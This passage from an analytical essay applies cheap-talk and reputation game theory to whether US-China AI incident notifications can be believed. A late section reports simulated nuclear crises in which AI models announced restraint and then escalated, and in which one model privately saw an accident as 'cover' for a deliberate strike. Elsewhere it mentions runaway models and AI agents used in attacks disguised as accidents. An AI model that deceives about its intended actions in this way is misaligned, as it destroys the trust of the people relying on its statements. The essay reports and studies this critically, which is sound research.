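When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. The intervals are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 long.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Share of the receiver's expected loss that the messages remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 81% |
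| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The last column shows how much the messages are worth to the receiver, compared with taking half its models offline every time. This value falls to zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias, a sender with a completely harmless fault wants a response of 0.25. It gets a response of 0 if it admits the fault is harmless, and 0.5 if it sends the same message as everyone else. Both are equally far from what it wants, and any sender with a slightly worse fault prefers the common message, so only babbling remains.

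The bias reflects two motives. The sender shares the danger, so suppose it loses 100 if its rival's response is as wrong as possible. It also benefits from slowing a competitor, so suppose it gains 10 if the rival takes everything offline rather than nothing. If the loss grows with the square of the error and the gain grows in proportion to the response, the bias is the gain divided by twice the loss, or 0.05. If the gain rises to 50, the bias reaches 0.25. In this example, words alone carry information only if the loss from the shared danger is more than twice the gain from misleading the rival.

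Babbling is still possible when the bias is tiny, but neither side would choose it. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) restates Crawford and Sobel's result that both sides' expected losses fall as the number of intervals rises. The sender can't shift the average response, which is 0.5 with or without messages, because the receiver allows for the bias. Being ignored therefore gains the sender nothing, and it leaves the rival reacting too much to trivial faults and too little to serious ones.

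The limit on messages applies to senders that lie whenever it pays. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for AI systems that advise people whose interests differ from the system's own. An adviser that distinguishes many more cases than the formula allows is revealing more than such a sender could in any equilibrium. Officials who dislike lying could also reveal more than the limit allows, but a rival would be unwise to count on it. The receiver must also have a fair idea of the sender's bias, and rival governments are often unsure of each other's.

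### Admissions of strength are more precise than claims of weakness

A government that wants to reassure its rival usually wants a weaker response, so its bias is in the opposite direction. This reverses the order of the intervals but doesn't change the limit on messages, which depends only on the size of the bias.

Consider again a government with a secret AI lead of 0 to 12 months. The sceptics assumed that it always wanted its rival to think the lead was as small as possible, in which case nothing it said could inform the rival. Suppose instead that it wants its rival to act as if the lead were only 0.6 months shorter than it is. It might not want a larger difference because a rival that thought itself nearly level might skip safety tests to try to get ahead. On a 12-month scale, 0.6 months is a bias of 0.05, which allows three distinct messages.

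| Message | True lead | Lead the rival assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Our lead is small" | 0 to 6.4 months | 3.2 months |
| "Our lead is moderate" | 6.4 to 10.4 months | 8.4 months |
| "Our lead is large" | 10.4 to 12 months | 11.2 months |

When a government admits to a large lead, its rival can place the true lead within 1.6 months, but a claim of a small lead leaves a range of more than six months. The rival therefore rightly treats a government with no lead as if it had one of 3.2 months. Governments with moderate leads are tempted to call them small, so the "small" category has to be wide enough to make that lie unattractive. No government is tempted to exaggerate its lead, so an admission of a large one is believable. Alexander Wolitzky (2024) makes the same point in lecture notes on cheap talk about a sender with the opposite bias, who can credibly admit to the lowest value. Kevin Smith,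 in lecture notes on financial disclosure, applies it to companies that want to look profitable, whose reports are most precise when results are bad.

This is a problem for AI notifications, because the message that would most reassure a rival is also the least precise. In this example, all messages carry no information once the government wants to hide three months or more of its lead. A government that hoped to make its lead decisive would probably want to hide more than that.

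### Talk before an arms race

Both sides in an arms race have secrets and both act, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model only one side has a secret and only the other acts. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied two governments that decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. If both hold back, each gets 0. The other payoffs to one government are as follows.

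| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | a − c |
| Hold back | −d | 0 |

Here c is a government's cost of building, which only that government knows. The loss from being the only one unarmed is d, which is larger than any possible c, and the advantage of being the only one armed is a. A government whose cost is below a builds regardless of what its rival does. Every other government would like both sides to hold back, but will build if it is afraid enough that its rival will.

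A few governments of the first kind can start a race. Suppose d is 10, a is 0.08, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so that 1 per cent of governments always build. A government that faces a 1 per cent chance of an armed rival does better to build if its own cost is below about 0.18, which is true of 2.2 per cent of governments. Once those build, so do all governments with costs below about 0.30, or 3.8 per cent. After 14 steps everybody builds, although 99 per cent of governments would have preferred that nobody did. Baliga and Sjöström proved that this is the only outcome without communication whenever low-cost governments are common enough, meaning that for every cost c, the share of governments with costs no higher than c, multiplied by d, is at least c.

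They then add cheap talk by letting each government call itself a "Hawk" or a "Dove" before it decides. Since every government wants its rival to hold back, one would expect them all to say "Dove", as Aumann's reasoning about his own game suggests. But governments also want to avoid being caught out by a rival's choice, and some care about that more than others. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström found, governments fall into three groups:

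- "Very tough" governments, which have the lowest costs, say "Dove" and build anyway, hoping to find the rival unarmed.
- "Fairly tough" governments say "Hawk". This provokes an arms race with any rival that says "Dove", but two governments that both say "Hawk" recognise each other as fairly tough and hold back. A fairly tough government therefore always knows what its rival will do.
- "Normal" governments say "Dove" and hold back if the rival says it too.

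With the numbers above, 14 per cent of governments are very tough, 6 per cent fairly tough and 80 per cent normal. Most very tough governments build out of fear, since only 1 per cent of all governments would build if they knew their rival was unarmed.

Normal and very tough governments are equally likely to say "Dove", so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Hearing the word slightly raises the chance that the sender is very tough, from 14.0 to 14.8 per cent. It still helps, because it rules out the fairly tough governments, which call themselves hawks. Their costs lie between those of the other two groups, and they would otherwise have spread fear from the very tough to the normal. A government facing a 14.8 per cent chance of an armed rival builds if its cost is below about 1.55. The very tough governments, whose costs are all below 1.12, therefore build, and the normal ones, whose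 costs are all above 1.58, do not.

The result depends heavily on how many governments would build in any case. With the same costs and the same d, raising a gives these outcomes:

| Governments that always build | Both hold back | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |

Without talk, both would build every time, so even the last row is a large improvement. But in roughly a quarter of that row's cases, a normal government holds back and faces an armed rival that had called itself a dove. Above about 7.6 per cent, this equilibrium disappears.

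Baliga and Sjöström proved that a simpler arrangement, in which all the tougher governments say "Hawk" and all the gentler ones say "Dove", always leads to an arms race. So the benefit depends on a middle group that is willing to look more aggressive than the governments it has most reason to fear. It is hard to picture a real cabinet doing this on purpose. Governments could also settle on babbling, or on a second informative equilibrium in which both sides hold back only about half the time, even when governments that always build are extremely rare. The benefit also requires a to be small, which it would not be if the only side to build gained a decisive lead.

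Baliga and Sjöström give the Anglo-German naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, as an example of an insincere dove. British leaders knew they could not easily judge Hitler's strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. In the model, a normal government takes the same risk and is sometimes deceived.

### Statements that risk a reaction

Germany's private hints to Russia about defending Austria, in 1876, were what economists call cheap talk, because sending them carried no direct penalty, but Trager explains why Russia could still learn from them. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, feared that an offended Russia would ally itself with France, Germany's bitterest enemy. He would not have run that risk if he had cared little about Austria, so the hints showed Russia that he cared a good deal.

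In Trager's model, a government may threaten a rival over some issue. The rival can give way, ignore the threat, or prepare for war and perhaps start one. If preparation would not help the rival, every government makes threats, so threats are uninformative. If preparation would help, a threat may turn the rival into a better-armed enemy, so governments that would not fight are less willing to make threats.

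In Trager's worked example, the rival initially sees a 14 per cent chance that the other government would fight. A threat raises that estimate to 31 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to 0. Governments that would fight always threaten, while about 36 per cent of the others do, so a government that would fight is about 2.8 times as likely to threaten as one that would not. Threats are informative because they risk provoking war. A threat raises the estimate from 14 to 49 per cent when the rival is more likely to respond with war, but only to 26 per cent when it is less likely to.

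But if the risk is too great, the governments most determined to fight stop making threats and attack without warning. Trager suggests that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor fits this pattern, since a threat would probably have led Iraq to mobilise its air defences rather than stop building. A government's silence therefore doesn't prove that it is peaceful. Trager notes that this also makes it harder for a government to show peaceful intentions by what it says.

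The theory therefore gives little support to notifications meant to reassure. A threat is informative because it may provoke the receiver. A promise of restraint is meant to calm the receiver, and a sender who plans to exploit the receiver would welcome that calm even more than one who plans to show restraint.

### Accident warnings and claims of restraint

An accident warning is more like Bismarck's hint. A government that reports that a model has escaped its laboratory's control admits incompetence, reveals that it has a model capable of escaping, and gives its rival a reason to demand concessions or strengthen its defences. Because a government would rather not disclose these things, one that does so most likely fears the accident more than the embarrassment.

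Suppose a government loses 5 by giving a warning, and a real accident would harm it by 20 more if its rival failed to act than if the rival acted. A government with a real accident gains 15 by giving the warning. A government with no accident loses 5 by inventing one, unless it benefits from the rival's reaction. If the rival would respond by shutting down its best models for a month, and the sender valued that month at 12, a false alarm would gain it a net 7. Warnings are therefore easier to believe when the sender asks for precautions that do little to slow the receiver down, such as blocking an address or changing some passwords.

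Neither of these reasons to believe a message applies to "We have paused training." The sender gives up nothing by saying it, and doesn't need the rival to know it in order to avoid a common harm.

Even a believable accident warning is weak evidence of whether the sender is restrained, since a government seeking to exploit its rivals would also want a runaway system stopped. But a warning can keep a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is the main purpose of the proposals to create a channel only for incidents.

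### A voluntary channel, and attacks disguised as accidents

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh make the case for the shared-danger view in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper, which predates the two governments' agreement to set up their own channel, recommends a voluntary one that is limited to communication, imposes no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage. It would cover dangers that both countries face, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups and the theft of models by third parties. To qualify, an incident would have to endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, which would exclude a model's gradual decline in performance. Civilian agencies would run the channel because military contacts are more likely to break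 off in a political dispute. The agencies would use it routinely so that it worked in an emergency.

Elmgren and Koh's political argument is close to Crawford and Sobel's economic one. American officials may fear that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh argue that the best safeguard is that both governments see roughly equal risk, since neither then has a reason to use the channel as leverage. They see signs of this in Washington's closer oversight of leading models after Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

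*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a related IAPS proposal by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, proposes regular meetings modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, share routine information, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Agreed definitions would help with vague language, but a very detailed severity scale might not. If the bias is 0.05, a ten-point scale can carry no more information than a three-point scale of "minor", "moderate" and "severe".

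Limiting the channel to shared dangers such as a runaway system also keeps the incentive to mislead small, because the two governments' interests overlap far more there than on how far ahead one of them is. But this leaves out most of what a worried rival wants to know.

If a government knows that its rival will not punish it for an accident, it will report more accidents. But by Trager's reasoning, each report is then weaker evidence of how seriously the sender takes the danger, because the sender risked less by making it.

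The most serious objection is that a government could disguise an attack as an accident. It might send an AI agent into its rival's power companies, then use the channel to apologise for a malfunction when the rival noticed. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by states through other mechanisms and keep disputes about who was responsible out of the channel. That is sensible for a technical office, but it assumes someone can already tell an accident from an attack, which is what the receiver needs to find out.

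An accident warning contains two claims. The first, that there is a dangerous system in the receiver's network, is against the sender's interest to admit. The second, that the sender did not mean to put it there, is a claim of restraint that an attacker would make too. Suppose the receiver has already found the system and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it arrived by accident. If a careless government and an attacking one would each call it an accident nine times in ten, the chance is still 80 per cent after the warning. A receiver that would retaliate at anything below 90 per cent would therefore still retaliate.

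A message is stronger evidence of an accident if it arrives before the receiver has noticed anything and explains where the agent is and how to remove it. A careless government might send such a message 60 per cent of the time, because it wants the agent stopped. An attacker might send it only 5 per cent of the time, because it would ruin the attack. At those rates, the message raises the chance of an accident from 80 to about 98 per cent. The receiver can also use the instructions before deciding whether to trust the sender, by trying them first on an isolated copy of its system.

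An attacker could reveal one intrusion to draw attention away from another, or hide something harmful in the instructions. The figure of one in 20 is therefore a guess about how attackers behave, and it would rise if they learned that early warnings were always believed. Honest warnings may also arrive too late. If an agent spreads through a network in minutes, the receiver may discover it before the government responsible has heard from its own laboratory, and a warning sent an hour later looks just like an attacker's excuse.

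## The reputation view: future dealings can make honesty pay

If the United States and China use their channel for years, rather than once as the arguments so far have mostly assumed, each has to consider how a lie today would affect its rival's response to later messages. On the reputation view, this concern can make even an uncheckable notification worth believing. For example, a receiver is more likely to accept a late apology for an escaped agent if the sender's last twenty warnings were accurate.

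### Telling the truth to be heard later

Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, explains how diplomacy can work even though its messages are cheap talk. States in her model meet in one dispute after another and care about some more than others. A state that cares little about the present dispute is tempted to bluff that it will fight. If its rival calls the bluff and it backs down, rivals are less likely to believe its threats for some time, and it may then fail to get its way in a dispute it would fight over. States therefore sometimes concede less important disputes instead of bluffing, so that rivals will believe them in more important ones.

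Sartori's best-known example is China's warning to the United States in 1950. China had vowed to take Taiwan, but it did not invade after President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait in June. In early October it warned, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into North Korea. American leaders took this for another bluff, and within weeks their troops were fighting a large Chinese army. The case fits the theory, but American officials also distrusted the ambassador and thought China too weak to fight. Either reason alone might have led them to ignore the warning.

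The theory applies to AI notifications only if lies come to light often enough. A rival can test a threat by defying it, but a government that falsely reports that nothing happened in its laboratories may never face such a test.

A reputation for honesty is different from a reputation for restraint. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a player that, before each move, learns something in private about its payoffs and then announces what it intends to do. Such a player can become known for keeping its word without making the same choice every time. A government could likewise be honest by announcing that it will train a dangerous model and then training it. Its rival would not learn much about the government's character but would know what it was doing, which may be enough to decide how to respond.

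### How large a temptation honesty can withstand

Suppose two governments exchange notifications in regular rounds. A false notification gives the sender a one-time gain of g. With probability p (the exposure chance), the receiver discovers the lie and ignores everything the sender says from the next round on. The receiver's trust is worth v to the sender in each round, for example because the receiver responds quickly to the sender's accident warnings. The sender values a benefit in the next round at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of the same benefit now.

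A sender whose lie comes to light loses v in every later round. In today's terms that is

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

The loss occurs with probability p, so honesty pays when

g ≤ pδv / (1 − δ)

If v is 1 and δ is 0.9, the receiver's future trust is worth 9 to the sender today. With an exposure chance of 0.5, the sender will stay honest if the temptation to lie is at most 4.5. With an exposure chance of 0.1, that limit falls to 0.9. If the exposure chance is 0.5 but δ is also 0.5, meaning the sender cares half as much about each round as about the one before, the limit is 0.5.

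A sender can be honest even when lies rarely come to light, but only if it is very patient. With a 0.1 chance of exposure, the limit reaches 4.5 only when δ is about 0.98.

The condition also assumes that the receiver never forgives. Sartori expects a bluffer to suffer only in the near future. On the shared-danger view, this may be because a government that ignores its rival's accident warnings endangers itself. If the receiver starts listening again after three rounds, the sender loses only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.4, instead of 9. The limit is then 1.2 with an exposure chance of 0.5, and 0.24 with an exposure chance of 0.1.

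A notification reassures only if the condition holds for the sender with the most to gain from lying. Suppose a restrained government has paused training, and an exploiting one has not but would gain 3 by claiming that it has. If the limit is 0.9, the exploiting government makes the false claim, so both governments send the same message and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the limit is 4.5, the exploiting government does better by admitting that it is still training, so the receiver can believe a government that reports a pause.

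### Whether a record carries over to the next dispute

The value of v depends on whether receivers judge a government by its past, and some scholars doubt this. In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer (1996) concluded from a series of crises before the First World War that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He compared deterrence theory with an account from social psychology, in which people attribute an adversary's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. On that account, a government that sees its rival back down assumes the rival had no choice and expects it to stand firm next time.

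Mercer was writing about resolve, but the same psychology implies that a receiver would attribute a rival's accurate notifications to circumstances and a false one to the rival's character. An honest rival would then earn no trust, and a government that its rival doesn't trust has nothing to lose by lying. In the honesty condition, v would therefore be close to zero.

Daryl Press, another political scientist, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the adversary's present power and interests rather than its record. Between 1958 and 1961 Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously. A government that judged AI notifications this way would ask what its rival stood to gain from a lie, as the sceptics do, and would give little weight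 to a record of twenty accurate reports.

By contrast, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, found in a statistical test that a country's past actions strongly predict new disputes. They ran the test because studies of decisions made during crises miss the disputes that a reputation prevented. The relationship extended beyond the circumstances of the earlier dispute and held after changes of leader, although it seems to carry over less well from one kind of issue to another.

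These studies concern resolve, so they don't show whether governments remember each other's lies about technical matters. The answer greatly affects the honesty condition. Suppose v is 1 if a lie about AI damages only the AI channel, but 3 if it also makes the rival doubt the sender's messages about warships and Taiwan. With δ at 0.9 and an exposure chance of 0.1, the sender would stay honest at temptations up to 2.7 instead of 0.9. Keeping technical exchanges apart from political disputes, as some proposals for a channel recommend, may protect the exchanges but also reduces what a sender risks by lying.

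### Building trust on small matters and spending it on a large one

Even a receiver with a perfect memory can draw the wrong conclusion from an honest record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Joel Sobel, 1985) studies a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. A friend gives accurate information because it wants to help. An enemy has a reason to do the same for a while, so that the receiver will believe it later, when it can gain more from a lie. The theory describes when an enemy benefits from using up its reputation in this way.

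Suppose the limit in the honesty condition is 4.5. An exploiting government will report every routine accident truthfully if lying about one would gain it only 0.2, but it will lie when it has an event to hide that is worth, say, 10. Fifty accurate reports about small matters may therefore leave the receiver no better able to tell which kind of sender it faces, because both kinds would have made them.

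The record is more informative if an exploiting sender might already have given in to temptation. Suppose it would have lied with probability 0.05 in each of ten rounds, and half its lies would have been discovered. It would then have a clean record after ten rounds about 78 per cent of the time. A restrained sender would always have a clean record, so ten clean rounds raise the receiver's belief that the sender is restrained from 0.5 to 0.56. The increase is small because the temptations were small.

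The receiver still gains something from an enemy that is building its reputation, because the information is accurate until the betrayal. Sobel offers the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. A receiver can also limit its losses by starting with minor matters and relying on the sender for more only gradually, in the hope that an impatient enemy will betray it early, while little is at stake. This is easier for a bank, which decides how much to lend a new customer, than for a government exchanging AI notifications. Neither government can arrange for a laboratory's first decisive advance to come only after ten moderately important ones.

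### Why honest reputations fade

Sobel's enemy loses its reputation in one betrayal. A government can also lose its reputation slowly when its rival sees only ambiguous evidence. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under such conditions nobody can permanently keep a reputation for behaviour against their short-term interest.

They illustrate the problem with a game that fits notifications well. In the version below, the sender's payoff comes first.

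| | Receiver trusts | Receiver ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Sender is honest | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Sender deceives | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The sender always gains 1 by deceiving, and the receiver does better to trust if the sender is more likely than not to be honest. In a single round, the sender deceives and the receiver ignores the notification. In the repeated game, a few senders are honest by nature, and the rest, the ordinary senders, lie when they benefit. The receiver never learns whether a notification was true and sees only a clean or a suspicious sign. Either sign can follow a true or a false notification, because honest governments make mistakes and liars are sometimes lucky.

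An ordinary sender must deceive at least some of the time. If it were certain to be honest in some round, it would behave like a naturally honest sender. A suspicious sign in that round would then not help the receiver tell which kind it was, so the receiver would have no reason to lower its opinion. The sender would risk nothing by lying, so it would lie. Over many rounds, the receiver learns from the signs that the sender is not naturally honest.

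Suppose that suspicious signs follow 10 per cent of true notifications and 50 per cent of false ones, and that the receiver expects an ordinary sender to lie every time. If the receiver is 99 per cent sure that the sender is honest by nature, one suspicious sign lowers this only to about 95 per cent, which does little damage to the sender's reputation. After nine lies in a row, however, about half of them followed by suspicious signs, the receiver's belief will typically have fallen to around 50 per cent. If the receiver could detect every lie, the first one would reveal that the sender was not honest by nature, and fear of that could keep the sender honest indefinitely.

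The result is less bleak than it sounds. Cripps and colleagues stress that reputation still works in the short run: a patient sender can expect an average payoff close to 2, counted from the start of the relationship. When the reputation has gone, the two sides can still respond to each other's conduct, as in the honesty condition. What they can achieve then depends on how well the signs separate truth from lies. If a is the chance of a clean sign after honesty and b the chance of one after a lie, the most that a patient sender can average is

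2 − (1 − a) / (a − b)

With the figures above, a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, which gives 1.75. If 80 per cent of lies looked clean instead of 50, the result would be 1, the payoff from mutual distrust. Many AI events are probably closer to the second case, because a single suspicious power reading or an odd remark by an engineer would be nearly as likely after a true report as after a false one.

Cripps and colleagues think reputations can last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about the sender's type. A change of government might do this. A new president could have more reason to be honest than one in the last year of a term, because the rival does not yet know what sort of leader it is dealing with.

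### Unverifiable reports that have to match

Two governments can do better than wait for signs if each privately observes something related to what the other observes. The economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed this in 2016 for two companies that agree to keep prices high. Each sees its own sales but not the other's prices, so neither can tell a secret price cut from a weak market. Their sales move together more closely when both keep to the agreement than when one cheats. Comparing sales reports can therefore discourage cheating, even though neither company can verify the other's report.

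In an example with invented numbers, two governments agree that each will assign staff and computers to look for AI agents running loose on the internet. In any month the number of such agents is equally likely to be high or low. If both governments look, they reach the same answer nine times in ten. A government that has secretly moved its computers to training has to guess, and matches the other's answer only half the time. At the end of each month both announce "high" or "low" simultaneously, and they end the arrangement if the answers differ.

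A government that has done its share of the work has good reason to report truthfully. If it saw "high", the other government probably did too, so reporting truthfully leads to a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, while lying leads to one 90 per cent of the time. A government that has not done the work faces a 50 per cent chance of a mismatch whatever it says.

If the arrangement is worth 1 a month to each government and δ is 0.9, its value to each, if both are honest, is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, allowing for the risk that an honest mismatch ends it. Cheating for a month raises the risk of a breakdown by 40 percentage points, which lowers the expected value of future cooperation by 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.3, or about 1.9. Each government complies if it would gain less than that by moving the computers. Without the reports, neither would notice that the other had stopped looking, so any gain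 would be enough to tempt them.

Cartels have used unchecked reports. In the early 1990s, producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, sent their sales figures to an employee of one of the companies, and any company that had exceeded its quota had to buy from those that had fallen short. Some members reportedly understated their sales. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, notes that many cartels exchange sales figures to check that members keep to their market shares, and argues that this may help cartels even if no one can verify the figures.

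The method requires each side to hold a piece of the evidence. Both sides may do so when the report concerns loose agents, flaws in widely used software, or criminals who attack both countries. But when a single laboratory makes an algorithmic advance, the rival has no observation of its own to compare with the report. The reports that governments could cross-check this way are mostly about shared dangers, where the sender already had less reason to lie.

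### The last round and the approach of powerful AI

All these arguments depend on a future in which the sender still wants its rival's trust. If both sides know which round will be the last, nothing deters the sender from lying in it, so the receiver ignores its message. The sender then has no trust to lose by lying in the second-to-last round, so the receiver ignores that message too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so honesty disappears from the start, even if the last round is a century away.

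Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty changes this conclusion. They re-examined a game in which a chain store faces a series of possible competitors in different towns. Fighting a competitor costs the store more than tolerating it, and if everyone is sure of this, every competitor enters. Suppose there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, and that a competitor stays out if it thinks a fight more likely than not. With one town left, that chance has to be above one half to keep the competitor out, but with ten left it only has to be above one half to the power of ten, or about one in a thousand, because even an ordinary store will fight early on to protect its reputation. By analogy, a small chance that a government is honest on principle could keep an unprincipled one honest through the early rounds, though it would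 begin to lie as the end approached.

In real diplomacy, nobody knows which round will be the last. A constant risk that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the rival's trust will stop mattering, an otherwise perfectly patient government has a δ of 0.9.

Short timelines to powerful AI could make that risk much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) that another group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A government might think that such AI would give its first owner a decisive lead, after which neither side would need the other's trust, although neither forecast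 predicts an end to diplomacy. The table shows what follows if the government expects the same risk every year, exchanges notifications once a year and values its rival's trust at 1 a year.

| Yearly chance that trust stops mattering | δ | Limit with exposure chance of 0.5 | Limit with exposure chance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 35% | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
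| 65% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

More frequent notifications help only a little. In the third row, quarterly exchanges would raise the limit from 0.50 to about 0.66 if half of all lies were still discovered before the next exchange. The sender would lose its rival's trust sooner, but a year of trust would be worth no more than before.

A possible decisive lead also raises g. If a government values such a lead at 60, a lie that raises its chance of getting one by 10 percentage points gains it 6, more than any limit in the table. The chance of exposure also falls, because discovery after the sender has secured its lead no longer matters.

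These effects are weaker if AI improves gradually. Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive military advantage without arguing that it will occur. They think it would require an extremely rapid leap in military capability and the power to undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could develop their own systems and stay roughly level. They would still need each other's trust in later years, and a government that expected this would have much more reason to be honest now.

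### Simulated crises between AI models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded what AI models announced and what they did over many rounds of a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each had a hidden score of up to 1,000, with the first use of a nuclear weapon in battle at 450. Payne counted an announcement and an action as matching if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

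Claude's behaviour resembled that of Sobel's enemy:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Its opponents rated its announcements highly credible 51 per cent of the time and not credible only 8 per cent. They could see its recent announcements and actions side by side, but Payne found that they did not adapt. Opponents were more distrustful of Gemini, whose actions matched its announcements only half the time across all levels combined.

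Payne interprets Claude's record as a deliberate effort to build trust and exploit it, but the figures alone do not establish this. Payne appears to have sorted the turns by the action taken, so unannounced jumps tend to fall in higher bands and bluffs in lower ones, which would produce part of the pattern even without a plan. In the example Payne quotes, Claude announced 175 but acted at 850, and the reason it gave was its desperate military position. This was on turn 40, the last the rules allowed, so it could equally be a case of the last-round problem.

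GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it was mostly restrained and lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, often by escalating late. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it built up a record of restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because of that record. GPT-5.2 had announced the campaign, but the rules hid each announcement until the next turn, and the game ended before then.

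GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines are a further problem for the reputation view. Its opponents escalated because they believed it would be restrained. A reputation for honest restraint can therefore harm a government whose rival is looking for someone to exploit. In the honesty condition, v would then be negative, and honesty would not be worthwhile however likely exposure was.

The games are weak evidence about governments. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that the deadlines came with different storylines, so the storylines may explain some of the change. Some storylines put strong pressure on the models. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. The models won by gaining territory, and the scoring did not reward them for being trustworthy after the game ended. Newer models have since replaced all three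 models.

The games are even weaker evidence about notifications that rivals cannot check, because the rules revealed every action at the end of the turn, so each model could see whether its rival had done what it said. The one important fact the models could hide from each other was whether an escalation had been an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the side responsible could say so publicly. In one case Claude reasoned privately that its rival's ignorance of an accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move.

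## The audience view: publics, courts and regulators may punish false statements

On the reputation view, a sender caught lying loses its rival's trust. Voters, party colleagues, courts or regulators at home may also punish a leader or company for a false notification. A rival that expects this could believe the notification without thinking well of the sender. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. They developed the idea to explain threats of war, and it fits threats much better than promises of restraint.

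### How an audience makes a threat believable

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon treated a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute was about and also suffers an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

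Suppose a leader demands something worth 10 and threatens war, but has no intention of fighting. The rival gives way with probability 0.6. If backing down costs the leader nothing at home, the bluff is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, and every leader would try it. If backing down costs 15 in lost support, the bluff is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0

and any larger penalty makes bluffing a losing bet. A leader who means to fight never pays the penalty, so the threat now helps the rival tell the two apart. The penalty can also change what the leader wants to do. One who would lose 8 by fighting would normally back down, but will fight if backing down costs 15.

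Fearon's model assumes that the penalty exists and works out what follows. It does not explain why an audience would impose the penalty, and *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) notes that theorists have had serious difficulty explaining this.

The mechanism also relies on two features of military threats. A rival can expose a bluff by defying it, as the reputation view also assumes, and backing down makes the home country look weak, which gives its public a reason to be angry. But a government that falsely says it has paused AI training may escape discovery for years, and its public may benefit from the AI it kept building.

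Scholars have paid much less attention to promises of restraint than to threats, although threats depend on these promises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a target has little reason to give in to a threat unless it believes the other side will hold back if it complies.

### How voters react to a broken promise of restraint

The political scientist Michael Tomz (2007) tested audience costs by surveying Americans about an imaginary crisis in which a foreign country invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. The empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points compared with staying out. Of those who explained their disapproval, 72 per cent objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

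If people dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) with 2,226 Americans recruited online, using a scenario close to Tomz's. Some participants also learned that the president had received new information and that military experts supported the change.

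| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| "We will send forces" | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
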